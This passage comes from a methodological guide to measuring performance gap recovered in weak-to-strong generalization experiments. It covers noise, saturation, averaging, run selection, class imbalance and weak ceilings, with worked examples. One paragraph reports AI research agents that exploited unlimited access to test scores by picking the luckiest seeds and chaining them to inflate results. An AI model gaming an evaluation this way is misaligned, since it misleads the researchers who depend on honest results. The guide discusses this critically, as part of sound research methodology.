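Some published results fall into the unbounded range. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) trained Llama2-70b on solutions written by three smaller models and tested it on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, on which all the models scored low. The published figures imply a ceiling of 17.8% and a score of 13.6% for one supervisor, Mistral-7b, a gap of 4.2 points. Each test problem therefore changes accuracy by 0.2 points and PGR by nearly 5 points.

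Plain training on Mistral's solutions gave a PGR of 19%, and the team's better method gave 29%, a difference of two problems out of 500. If the errors are independent, the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling is only about 1.8 times its standard error, so neither PGR has a finite confidence interval. With Gemma-2b as supervisor, a shortfall of eight problems gave plain training a PGR of −26%, which looks like a serious failure.

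Yang and colleagues reported PGRs in an appendix but used accuracy in the main text. They commented that the variations in PGR across weak models "do not provide meaningful insights", but didn't explain why. Noise is a good explanation for MATH, but less so for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with 1,319 test items and wider gaps. On GSM8K, the student trained by Mistral had the highest accuracy of the three, 68.4%, but the lowest PGR, 71%. Mistral scored 59.5% by itself, which left a gap of only 12 points, while Gemma scored 25.2%, which left a gap of about 47. Because the PGRs are measured from different starting points, ranking students by them is misleading even when there is little noise.

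### When there is no gap

On the four datasets that EleutherAI dropped, every model's AUROC was above 0.999, so the gap is less than 0.001 and PGR is close to zero divided by zero. Recording PGR as 0 (failure) or 1 (success) would be arbitrary, because matching the ceiling and gaining nothing over the supervisor are practically the same result here. EleutherAI was therefore right to drop them.

This is called saturation, and it is easy to spot at the top of the scale. Noisy labels and heavy class imbalance can also push the three scores together lower down. A dataset on which every model scores 0.75 is as uninformative about recovery as one on which every model scores 0.999.

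Leaving datasets out limits the average to tasks that are difficult for the supervisor. EleutherAI's exclusions also removed most of the evidence on moral judgement. Anyone who drops datasets should name them and give their three scores. Testing on harder items may restore the gap. Using a smaller supervisor also widens it, but this makes the weak labels worse, and the resulting PGR comes from a different experiment.

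Datasets that are close to saturation cause more trouble than fully saturated ones because they still produce a PGR. If the supervisor has an AUROC of 0.95 and the ceiling is 0.97, a perfect student would have a PGR of 2.5, while a student that ranks items at random (AUROC 0.5) would have a PGR of −22.5. The ratio can fall much further than it can rise, so an occasional bad run tends to drag down any average that includes such datasets.

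EleutherAI had a similar problem when it trained simple probes on its strong model's activations, using the weak labels. One probe gave each item the usual label of the 50 most similar items, and the other was a linear classifier. The probes did poorly on many datasets and occasionally beat the fine-tuned student. EleutherAI notes that its first chart of these results cuts off some points with extremely low PGRs, so a reader who estimates an average from the visible points will get one that is too high. When it later compared probe settings, EleutherAI plotted the plain difference in AUROC between the probe and the weak labels, which stays bounded because it has no divisor.

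### Averaging over several tasks

A claim that safety tasks recover less than ordinary ones usually rests on an average, commonly the mean PGR, the median PGR, or the average gain divided by the average gap (a ratio of means). The result can depend on which one is used. The table shows invented scores for two families of three tasks.

| Family | Gap | Gain over supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
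| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.50 |
| Safety | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Safety | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.50 |

| Way of averaging | Ordinary | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the PGRs | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Median PGR | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Ratio of means | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Safety recovers far less by the mean of the PGRs, slightly more by the median, and the same amount by the ratio of means. The large deficit in the first row comes entirely from the two tasks with a gap of 0.02, where PGR would have no finite confidence interval if each score had a standard error of 0.01. Without those two tasks, safety recovers more by all three measures, at about 0.57 versus 0.44.

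The ratio of means equals the average of the PGRs weighted by gap size, so the least reliable tasks count least and it is the steadiest of the three. If every score has a standard error of 0.01, the standard error is about 0.07 for the ordinary family's ratio of means and about 0.3 for its mean PGR. However, a single task with a very wide gap can dominate the ratio of means.

The median resists outliers, but in a small family of tasks it depends on only one or two of them, and it ignores how wide their gaps are. It works well for the 22 benchmarks where Burns and colleagues used it. But reward modelling is a single task, so their headline contrast compares the median of 22 results with one result. Some of the 22 must be below the median, so a fairer comparison would show where reward modelling falls among the individual benchmarks.

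The choice between a mean of PGRs and a ratio of means doesn't always matter. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* scores a student with several supervisors by averaging its PGRs against each of them. On slot filling, the best student trained on all five has a mean PGR of 0.67, and the ratio of means from the same scores is also 0.67, because the five gaps are similar. Calculating both is a quick test. If they disagree, one or two tasks with small gaps are probably responsible.

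### Choosing the best run

Reporting the best of several runs can distort PGR even when the gap is wide. If a student's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of ten runs will on average beat the typical run by about 0.015. Reporting that run adds 0.08 to PGR with a gap of 0.20, and 0.51 with a gap of 0.03. Reporting the best of three adds 0.04 and 0.28, respectively.

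In the slot-filling experiments, for example, the three runs had PGRs of 0.490, 0.813 and 0.813 after an extra round of preference training. The paper reports all three and their average of 0.705. Reporting only the best model would have given 0.81.

Keeping only the best ceiling run can also lower PGR. If a team trains the ceiling with ten seeds and keeps the best, but trains the student only once, the measured gap will be too wide. With a true gap of 0.03 and a gain of 0.015, PGR is 0.5, but it falls to 0.33 if selection widens the gap to 0.045. The supervisor, the student and the ceiling should all get the same number of runs, and the report should average each model's results.

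Picking the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) from a training run has the same effect. When Burns and colleagues used ground-truth scores to choose it, PGR on reward modelling was around 5 points higher than at the end of training. On the language benchmarks, it was 10 points higher than with the legitimate method of stopping on weak labels. A team comparing its PGR with a published one should therefore check how each experiment decided when to stop, since the stopping rule could account for much of a difference of this size.

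Early stopping improves accuracy partly because students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors, so some of the improvement is real. But Burns and colleagues note that their best accuracies may be slightly too high because the evaluations were noisy. The peak of a noisy accuracy curve is partly luck, and a single test set can't separate that luck from the real benefit. Choosing the checkpoint on half of the test items and scoring it on the other half would remove most of the luck while keeping the benefit.

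Automated research makes the problem worse, because software agents can try far more runs than people can. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the AI agents had unlimited access to PGR scores, which in effect turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the luckiest model, used it to train the next one, and repeated the cycle. Limiting score requests helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues recommend testing any method found this way on datasets that played no part in the search. They don't say how much selecting seeds raised PGR.

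Using many seeds is legitimate if ground truth isn't used to choose among them. One of the agents' best methods trained 16 copies of the student with different seeds, trimmed the outlying predictions and combined the rest. This reduces the variance of the student's score, whereas picking the luckiest seed exploits that variance to get a higher score.

### Measures that don't divide by the gap

The simplest alternative to PGR is the absolute gain, the student's score minus the supervisor's. If each score has a standard error of 0.01, the gain has a standard error of about 0.014, however narrow the gap is. The gain doesn't show how much more the student could have improved, so it is best reported alongside the gap. A gain of 0.015 ± 0.014 on a gap of 0.03 ± 0.014 is inconclusive, but a PGR of 0.5 calculated from the same scores looks like a finding.

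Absolute gain can also be measured when there is no ceiling. Yang and colleagues ran one experiment on OlympicArena, a set of olympiad-level problems, using 6,020 training problems without answers. A ceiling can't be trained on such data, so they compared accuracies on 313 test problems that did have answers. The supervisor, Llama3-8b-instruct, scored 11.8%. The student, Llama3-70b, scored 12.5% after plain training on the supervisor's solutions and 15.7% with the team's full method. These gains over the supervisor amount to two problems and twelve problems. The larger gain, 3.8 points, has a standard error of nearly 3 points if the errors are independent, so absolute gains need error bars as much as ratios do.

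*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the outperforming ratio, which uses a different reference model. It compares the student with a strong model trained directly on the small set of ground-truth labels that the supervisor learned from. The ratio is the directly trained model's excess risk divided by the student's, where excess risk is the average squared distance between a model's predictions and the true values. A ratio above 1 means that training on the weak labels worked better than training the strong model on the few ground-truth labels, and a ratio below 1 means it worked worse.

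The outperforming ratio and PGR can give conflicting results. In one of their simulations, where the student and supervisor relied on heavily overlapping features, the student beat its supervisor, so PGR was positive. But it did worse than the strong model trained directly on the labels, so the outperforming ratio was below 1. The two measures also depend differently on the amount of labelled data. When neither model's features fit the task perfectly, the guaranteed minimum for PGR in their theory is highest with the smallest labelled set the theory allows, while the minimum for the outperforming ratio is highest at some intermediate size. They ran each simulation 40 times, which shows the variation much better than three seeds do.

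The outperforming ratio divides by the student's own error, so a narrow gap between supervisor and ceiling doesn't make it unstable, but a nearly perfect student does. For example, an error of 0.002 divided by one of 0.001 gives a ratio of 2, even though the two errors differ by only 0.001.

The outperforming ratio also adds little in experiments that follow the original design. Burns and colleagues gave half of the labelled data to the supervisor, and a strong model trained on that half should do about as well as the ceiling. The ratio would then be below 1 whenever the student falls short of the ceiling, which PGR already shows. The ratio is more useful when ground-truth labels are scarce, as they often are for safety traits that need expert judgement.

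### A procedure

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to repair, so the first steps come before the student's training.

1. Train the supervisor and the ceiling first and measure the gap, using items that will not be in the final test set. If the same items decide whether the gap is wide enough and then supply the PGR, a gap that passed by luck will distort the result.

2. Fix a minimum gap in advance. For a PGR between 0 and 1, the standard error of PGR is at most 1.41 times the standard error of a single score, divided by the gap. Telling a recovery of 0.1 from one of 0.5 with some confidence takes a standard error of about 0.1, so the gap should be at least 14 times the standard error of a score. With scores accurate to 0.01, that is a gap of 0.14.

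3. If the gap is too narrow, consider a larger test set. A gap of 0.03 would need about 36,000 items for models that are 80% accurate, or fewer if the three models tend to get the same items wrong. More items do nothing about variation between training runs, which needs more seeds.

4. Decide beforehand how many seeds each model gets, when training stops, and how to average over tasks. The stopping rule for the student should use weak labels only.

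5. Report the three raw scores for every task, with the number of test items and the variation between seeds. Readers can then recalculate everything else, including any measure that the report left out.

6. Report PGR with Fieller's interval. If the interval is unbounded, give the gain and the gap and leave PGR out.

7. Test the difference between the safety task and the ordinary task directly. Suppose that safety has a PGR of 0.10 and the ordinary task 0.50, each with a gap of 0.20 and scores accurate to 0.01. The difference of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.09, which makes it a real deficit. With gaps of 0.05 the standard error would be about 0.36, and the same two figures would give salience nothing to explain.

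## Check class balance and the choice of score

Even when the gap is wide, PGR can be misleading if it is computed from the wrong score. Plain accuracy is a poor score when one answer is much more common than the other, as often happens in data about harm. Checking for this, like checking the size of the gap, requires no new training.

### How rare harmful items are

Most people ask chatbots ordinary questions, so a dataset that samples real traffic contains few harmful items. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled queries that people had typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. An automatic filter set aside the plainly harmless ones, and the researchers labelled the rest by hand. Of the 10,166 queries, 7.1% were toxic.

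Larger collections give similar rates. In *WildChat* (2024), a set of ChatGPT logs, at least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10.5% of the users' messages and 6.6% of the chatbot's. *ShareChat* (2025) found toxic user messages in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detection method. The rates were 3% to 4% on Perplexity and 11% to 13% on Grok. All these rates are rough because automatic detectors can miss most toxic messages. On ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic queries and Perspective API caught 2.7%.

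Researchers build other datasets by adding harmless examples to a collection of harmful ones, so they choose the class balance themselves. Ye and colleagues' prompts are 56% unsafe, so class imbalance is unlikely to explain the PGR of 0.18 on them.

When harmful items are rare, a good detector and a bad one can have similar accuracy. Lin and colleagues therefore reported precision (the share of flagged items that are toxic), recall (the share of toxic items that the detector flags) and F1, which combines them. Perspective API missed 97% of toxic queries and had an F1 of 5.3%. A small language model that they trained on ToxicChat had a recall of 68.7% and an F1 of 72.1%. Those figures imply accuracies of roughly 93% and 96%, a difference of only three points.

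### One set of models, two recovery figures

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a model flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that the model does not flag.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
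|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.40 | 0.05 | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.895 | 0.675 |
| Student | 0.70 | 0.08 | 70 of 100 | 72 of 900 | 0.898 | 0.810 |
| Ceiling | 0.80 | 0.05 | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.935 | 0.875 |

The two scores give very different recoveries:

PGR in accuracy = (0.898 − 0.895) / (0.935 − 0.895) = 0.075

PGR in balanced accuracy = (0.810 − 0.675) / (0.875 − 0.675) = 0.675

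The student catches 30 more harmful items than its supervisor and wrongly flags 27 more harmless ones. Accuracy counts both changes equally, which leaves a net gain of three correct items in 1,000. Balanced accuracy gives each harmful item nine times the weight of a harmless one, because there are nine times as many harmless items. A program that called everything harmless would have an accuracy of 0.900, better than both the supervisor and the student, but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

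With the recalls and false-positive rates fixed, the PGR in accuracy depends only on the mix of test items. For these three models it is

PGR = 0.75 − 0.075 × (harmless items / harmful items)

| Share of harmful items in the test set | PGR in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.675 |
| 20% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.075 |
| 7.1%, as in ToxicChat | −0.23 |
| 5% | −0.675 |

Accuracy is a valid score in these cases. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed harmful item, the student is hardly more useful than its supervisor on a set with 10% harmful items. But the salience hypothesis is about whether the student can tell harmful items from harmless ones, and adding harmless items to the test set shouldn't change that.

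Using accuracy also shrinks the gap from 0.20 to 0.04, which makes the ratio less stable. Balanced accuracy has a statistical drawback too, because half of it depends on just 100 harmful items. The student's recall of 0.70 has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. Adding harmful items to the test set reduces the error in balanced accuracy much more than adding harmless ones.

Burns and colleagues avoided class imbalance by dropping surplus items from any dataset where one class exceeded 55%, and by keeping equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each multiple-choice question. Their test sets were balanced too, so their accuracies are also balanced accuracies. A PGR computed from plain accuracy on a naturally imbalanced harm dataset is therefore not comparable with their benchmark figures, though using balanced accuracy brings it closer.

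Balancing ToxicChat by dropping items would leave about 1,440 of its 10,166 queries, and the result would depend on which harmless queries were kept. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reduces this dependence by repeating the random draw with five seeds and averaging the scores. On a test set, balanced accuracy corrects for class imbalance without discarding any items.

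### What imbalance does during training

Rescoring does nothing about a shortage of harmful items in the training data.

A model that trains mostly on harmless items does well by answering "harmless" whenever it is unsure, so a weak supervisor tends to miss harmful ones. If the supervisor in the example labelled 1,000 training items with the same class balance, it would mark 85 as harmful, and only 40 of those labels would be right. The student would also train on 60 harmful items labelled "harmless".

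Whether the student repeats this bias depends on the kind of error. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that a student that learns by a linear rule, such as a linear layer trained on top of a frozen model, inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

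A general lean towards "harmless" is about the easiest error for a student to represent, because it can reproduce the lean by shifting all its predictions by the same amount. Li and Cai's reasoning implies that the student would inherit all of this lean, even if it filtered out mistakes on individual items. Their theory doesn't cover full fine-tuning of a language model, so this prediction still needs testing.

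A student that inherits its weak supervisor's bias toward one answer may still have learned the concept. If every item's score drops by the same amount, the ranking of the items doesn't change, but fewer items pass the decision threshold above which the model answers "harmful", usually a probability of 0.5.

Changing the threshold can change PGR a lot. If each model's scores for harmful and harmless items form two bell curves of equal width, raising the student's threshold until it flags 5% of harmless items instead of 8% lowers its recall from 0.70 to 0.61. Its PGR in accuracy rises from 0.075 to 0.53, while its PGR in balanced accuracy falls from 0.675 to 0.53. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Under the same assumption, the AUROCs of the weak supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling are 0.837, 0.914 and 0.961, which gives a PGR of 0.62.

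A quick test for a shifted threshold is to compare the share of items each model flags with the true share of harmful items. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* calls the flagged share the predicted prevalence and abbreviates it to PPV, which elsewhere usually means precision. In the example, 10% of items are harmful, and the supervisor flags 8.5%, the student 14.2% and the ceiling 12.5%.

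Thresholds can also shift towards "harmful". In the same paper, language models given one sentence at a time often caught more than 85% to 95% of the harmful sentences, but their overall scores were only moderate, which suggests many false alarms. A researcher can choose a new threshold for each model on held-out items. If the researcher uses ground-truth labels to do this, the student's new score is useful as a diagnosis but isn't a fair result, because a real weak supervisor could not have provided those labels.

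Some training methods also assume balanced classes. The auxiliary confidence loss trains the student on a blend of the weak label and the student's own answer, which is first converted to yes or no. Burns and colleagues set the threshold for this conversion so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". If 10% of a dataset is harmful, a batch of 32 contains about three harmful items on average, but this rule would mark 16 as harmful. Even if the student ranked every item perfectly, the loss would push it towards calling about 13 harmless items harmful. For the largest students, their own answers made up as much as three quarters of the blend.

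In a footnote, they advise calculating the proportion from the weak model's predictions when the data are unbalanced. That would work for the supervisor in the example, which flags 8.5% of items, but a supervisor that flagged only 2% would pass its bias on to the student.

The confidence methods that did poorly on highly imbalanced data were simpler losses that only reward the student for giving probabilities far from 0.5. They also did poorly without the half-and-half rule. Burns and colleagues don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a student can get a low loss by confidently calling everything harmless, which also agrees with most of the weak labels. A researcher who gets a low PGR from a confidence method on imbalanced data should repeat the run with plain training before blaming salience.

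### Group imbalance

Class imbalance means that one answer is rare, while group imbalance means that one kind of item is rare. A dataset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items can still have group imbalance. If nearly all the harmful requests are rude, for example, a model can score well by detecting rudeness but miss harmful requests that are polite. Researchers call a misleading link like this one between rudeness and harm a spurious correlation.

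ToxicChat contains such a group. About a quarter of its toxic queries are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to trick the chatbot into writing toxic text with a request that looks partly harmless. Lin and colleagues trained a model on six older toxicity datasets combined, and it caught 37% of the toxic queries but only 5% of the jailbreaks. Balanced accuracy would not show this gap, because it averages over all the harmful items.

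Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out when a student still beats its supervisor on such data. Their theory covers linear regression on the features of a pretrained model. The result depends on the minority group's share in each of three datasets: the supervisor's labelled data (l), the unlabelled data that the student trains on (u), and the test set (t). If the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and there is plenty of unlabelled data, the student's gain is proportional to

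k + S × [(t − l)² − (u − l)²]

Here k is the number of dimensions that the supervisor uses to represent the groups, and S measures how far apart the groups are in that representation, relative to the spread within each group. When u equals l, the expression is always positive, so the student beats its supervisor, but the student can do worse when they differ. With l = 0.4, u = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the term in square brackets is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, so the gain is negative if S is more than 12.5 times k, and more unlabelled data wouldn't help.

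Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets. In one of them, Waterbirds, the background doesn't match the type of bird in about 5% of the training images. They paired five pretrained image models and trained only the final classification layer. When the supervisor was trained on evenly mixed groups, the student's gain grew as they added more of the minority group to the unlabelled data. When the supervisor was trained on the original skewed data, the student gained on all four datasets if its own data were equally skewed, but the gain shrank as they made the student's data more balanced.

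Balancing only the student's data can therefore backfire. In the design Burns and colleagues used, both halves come from the same dataset, so their class mixes roughly match. That match is not guaranteed when a researcher trains a supervisor on social media posts and then uses it to label chatbot queries. The experiments used images and mostly frozen models, though, so it is unclear how large the effect would be for text about harm.

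The team also proposed a remedy that doesn't require identifying the groups. After the usual training, they retrained the student on only the items it was most confident about, using a loss less sensitive to wrong labels. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. Relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training, accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 21% on Waterbirds and by 4% and 8% on the two other datasets where they could measure it. When the supervisor's data were skewed and the student's were balanced, part of the benefit came from dropping minority items, which brought the student's mix of groups closer to the supervisor's.

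### Why pairwise preferences are different

Class imbalance can't explain the low recovery on reward modelling. Each item is a pair of replies, labelled by whether the person preferred the second one. The order of the replies is arbitrary, and swapping them flips the label without changing the preference. So there is no rare class, and always choosing the second reply would be right half the time if the order is random.

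The reward models that Burns and colleagues trained also pick the same reply whichever one comes first. Each model scores the two replies separately, subtracts the first score from the second, and converts the difference into a probability. A bias that adds the same amount to every score cancels out. The supervisor, the student and the ceiling all work this way, so none of them can favour a reply because of its position.

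Other ways of setting up preference data can bring the problem back. A model that reads both replies in a single prompt may favour whichever comes first, which a researcher can detect by testing every pair in both orders. If the model instead labels each reply separately as harmful or harmless, the task becomes detection, and harmful replies may again be rare. Group imbalance is possible in any format. If only a few pairs depend on harm and the rest on accuracy or style, a model can predict most preferences without learning anything about harm.

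### Which score to use

The table shows the PGR under each score for the three models in the example. The AUROC values and the last row rely on the bell-curve assumption.

| Score | PGR | Depends on the share of harmful items? | Depends on the models' thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.075 | Yes | Yes |
| Precision | 0.13 | Yes | Yes |
| F1 | 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.675 | No | Yes |
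| Recall | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| AUROC | 0.62 | No | No |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.34 | No | No |

Balanced accuracy is a sensible default when the models will give yes-or-no answers. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Balanced Accuracy* for choosing classifiers that measure how often AI systems misbehave, and show that it is equivalent to Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. J matters because the measured rate of harm equals the classifier's false-positive rate plus J times the true rate. If two chatbots' true rates of harmful replies differ by 10 points, the measured difference would be 3.5 points with the supervisor in the example (J = 0.35) and 6.2 points with the student (J = 0.62).

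Balanced accuracy does not show how many flags would be false alarms in practice. When 10% of items are harmful, about half of the student's flags are correct. If one item in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct, yet the student's balanced accuracy would still be 0.81.

AUROC is better for judging what the models have learned, because an inherited lean or a badly placed threshold doesn't affect it. Its suitability for imbalanced data is disputed. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats a common warning that AUROC can mislead when one class is very rare, because the many ordinary items dominate it, and recommends the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) instead. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that AUPRC isn't generally better, and shows that it can favour improvements for subgroups in which positive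 labels are more common, which may widen disparities between groups. For PGR, AUROC has the practical advantage of not depending on how many harmless items the dataset includes.

That independence makes AUROC less informative about deployment. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) points out that even a 5% false-positive rate would be unacceptable in a chatbot, because most prompts are harmless and many ordinary users would lose service. It favors measuring recall at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. In the example, the student recovers 62% of the gap in AUROC but only 34% of the gap in recall at that rate. Measuring such low rates requires a large test set. With 900 harmless items, a single false alarm already exceeds 0.1%, and a test set needs about 10,000 harmless items to produce ten expected false alarms at that rate.

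Precision and recall are the right scores for deciding whether a detector is good enough to use, provided the test set has the same class mix as real traffic. On an evenly split test set, the student's precision would be 0.90 instead of 0.49. Reporting precision and recall separately is safer than relying on F1, which can rise while a model gets worse. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), adding a retrieval step to a moderation model raised its F1 on a hate-speech dataset from 57.3% to 59.3%, while accuracy fell from 56.1% to 43.3% and AUROC from 0.604 to 0.515, close to chance. The final F1 and accuracy imply that the model correctly cleared only about 2% of all items, so it was probably flagging far too much.

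Comparing PGRs computed from different scores helps to find the cause of a low PGR. If PGR is low with accuracy but normal with balanced accuracy, the cause is the mix of test items. If it is low with balanced accuracy but normal with AUROC, the thresholds are the more likely cause. If it is also low with AUROC, imbalance may still have affected the training, and checking this requires balancing both halves of the training data and retraining all three models.

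## Check the ceiling: a strong model that is itself poor at the task

A strong model that can't do the task even with correct labels has little ability for weak labels to bring out. This can explain why all the scores are low, but it rarely explains a low PGR, although people often cite it as the reason. A poor ceiling shrinks the gap that PGR divides by, which makes the ratio larger.

### What a lower ceiling does to the ratio

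Suppose the supervisor scores 0.60, the student 0.65 and the ceiling 0.70. PGR is then 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. If more careful training raises the ceiling to 0.80, the student's PGR falls to 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, even though its predictions have not changed.

The table shows the PGR of three students of the same supervisor, for ceilings from very poor to very good.

| Ceiling | Student at 0.65 | Student at 0.60 | Student at 0.57 |
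|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 2.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 0.65 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.10 |

A poor ceiling lowers PGR only in the last column, where the student scores below its supervisor and dividing by the small gap between supervisor and ceiling magnifies the loss. A poor ceiling therefore can't explain a low but positive PGR.

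The calculation holds the student's score fixed, but whatever keeps the ceiling low often lowers the student's score too. Suppose the supervisor scores 0.60, and good training would give a ceiling of 0.80 and a student score of 0.70, for a PGR of 0.5. If bad training settings lower the ceiling to 0.70 and the student to 0.62, PGR falls to 0.2, because the student has lost four fifths of its lead over the supervisor and the ceiling has lost half. If both had lost half, PGR would still be 0.5.

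If a safety task's ceiling is further below what the model could reach than an ordinary task's ceiling is, the safety PGR is too high by comparison, and the true deficit is larger than it looks.

### The ImageNet comparison

The AlexNet experiment by Burns and colleagues shows the effect in real models. It used two strong models, a ResNet-50 and a more capable vision transformer, ViT-B/8. The students and ceilings were all linear classifiers on the frozen models' activations, trained on 40,000 ImageNet images and tested on 10,000 others.

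| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The ViT-B/8 student is 3.5 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 student but has a lower PGR. The ViT-B/8 student gained 7.6 points over AlexNet and the ResNet-50 student gained 4.1, but their ceilings are 18.3 and 7.1 points above AlexNet. If the ViT-B/8 ceiling had been badly trained and reached only 63.7%, the same student would have had a PGR of 107%.

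The ViT-B/8 student is the better choice for image classification, but it is more worrying for someone who wants to know how much ability weak labels leave unused. It is 10.7 points short of its ceiling, while the ResNet-50 student is only 3.0 points short.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 40,000 images provide about 40 labelled examples of each. More labels would probably have raised both ceilings and lowered both PGRs.

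A PGR that falls as the student gets larger doesn't always have this harmless explanation. On chess puzzles, PGR also fell with student size, but the students' accuracy levelled off and may have started to decline.

### Four reasons for a low ceiling

| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | The score is still rising with the last labels added | Train on a quarter, half and all of the labels |
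| Poor tuning | A prompted or smaller model does as well | Try other learning rates, training lengths and answer formats |
| Task beyond the model | More labels don't help, but a larger model does much better | Train or prompt a larger model |
| Contested labels | Models of every size level off at about the same score | Have several people relabel part of the test set |

Safety experiments are prone to the first problem because careful labels are expensive. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the harmlessness study described earlier, trained its ceilings on 4,000 pairs of replies, which may or may not be enough. Training the same models on 2,000 pairs would help to settle this. If the score rises clearly between 2,000 and 4,000 pairs, it would probably rise further at 8,000.

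Poor tuning can be harder to spot. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) fine-tuned open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on four tasks, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs throughout. On one of the tasks, the school-level math word problems in GSM8K, the ceiling models solved only 7.4% to 12.6%.

The answer format probably explains most of that. Guo and Yang's prompt asked for the number on the first line and a brief explanation on the second. A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't help the model find the answer.

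Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers on GSM8K. Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 74.8% of problems when it reasoned step by step and 14.6% when it answered directly. The 70-billion-parameter ceiling solved 80.4% and 30.9%. (The table's caption attributes the numbers to DeepSeek models, but they match the paper's Llama 3 results.) PGR was also higher with step-by-step solutions, at 7% compared with −6% for direct answers.

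In Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling experiments, extra fine-tuning on reply text raised the ceiling's score as well as the students', so the original ceiling was also below what the model could do. Measured against that ceiling, the improvement in PGR would have looked larger.

In another experiment, they graded each benchmark item by the smallest model that consistently got it right after training on ground truth. They trained models only on items up to a given difficulty, keeping the number of items constant. Including harder items usually helped, but smaller models began to do worse once the training set contained items beyond their ability, even though every label was correct. A small ceiling model may therefore do better without the hardest training items.

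On some of the benchmarks, larger models did worse than smaller ones even with ground-truth labels. The largest model is a poor reference in those cases, and running the ceiling at several model sizes would reveal the problem.

Contested labels limit the ceiling model's score, as they do any model's. The ceiling model can also learn the annotators' errors, which changes the ratio in ways that have to be calculated separately.

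### When the supervisor beats the ceiling

In the last of the four model pairs that Guo and Yang tested, Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B. The supervisor scored higher than the ceiling on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, and on the commonsense part of ETHICS, which asks whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. They called PGR invalid in these cases and left the table cells blank.

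They were right to do so, because a negative gap reverses the sign of the ratio. On HellaSwag, the supervisor scored 0.894 and the ceiling 0.891. A student trained on plain weak labels scored 0.866, worse than both, but its PGR would be 9.3. A student trained on a filtered set of weak labels scored 0.900, better than both, but its PGR would be −2.

Llama3-8B is newer and slightly larger than Mistral-7B, but it performed worse at moral judgement with this training. Its ceiling on ETHICS was 0.865, compared with 0.898 for Mistral-7B when that model was used as the strong model. Choosing the strong model by parameter count or release date can therefore produce a pair with no performance gap for weak-to-strong training to recover.

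The table gives the results for students trained on plain weak labels.

| Task | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Published PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 0.790 | 0.672 | 0.842 | −2.250 |
| ETHICS | Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 0.790 | 0.734 | 0.898 | −0.517 |
| ETHICS | Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 0.790 | 0.605 | 0.865 | −2.443 |
| ETHICS | Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 0.894 | 0.669 | 0.865 | Undefined |
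| GSM8K | Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 0.058 | 0.062 | 0.074 | 0.239 |
| GSM8K | Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.012 |
| GSM8K | Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 0.058 | 0.071 | 0.126 | 0.192 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 0.116 | 0.092 | 0.126 | −2.432 |

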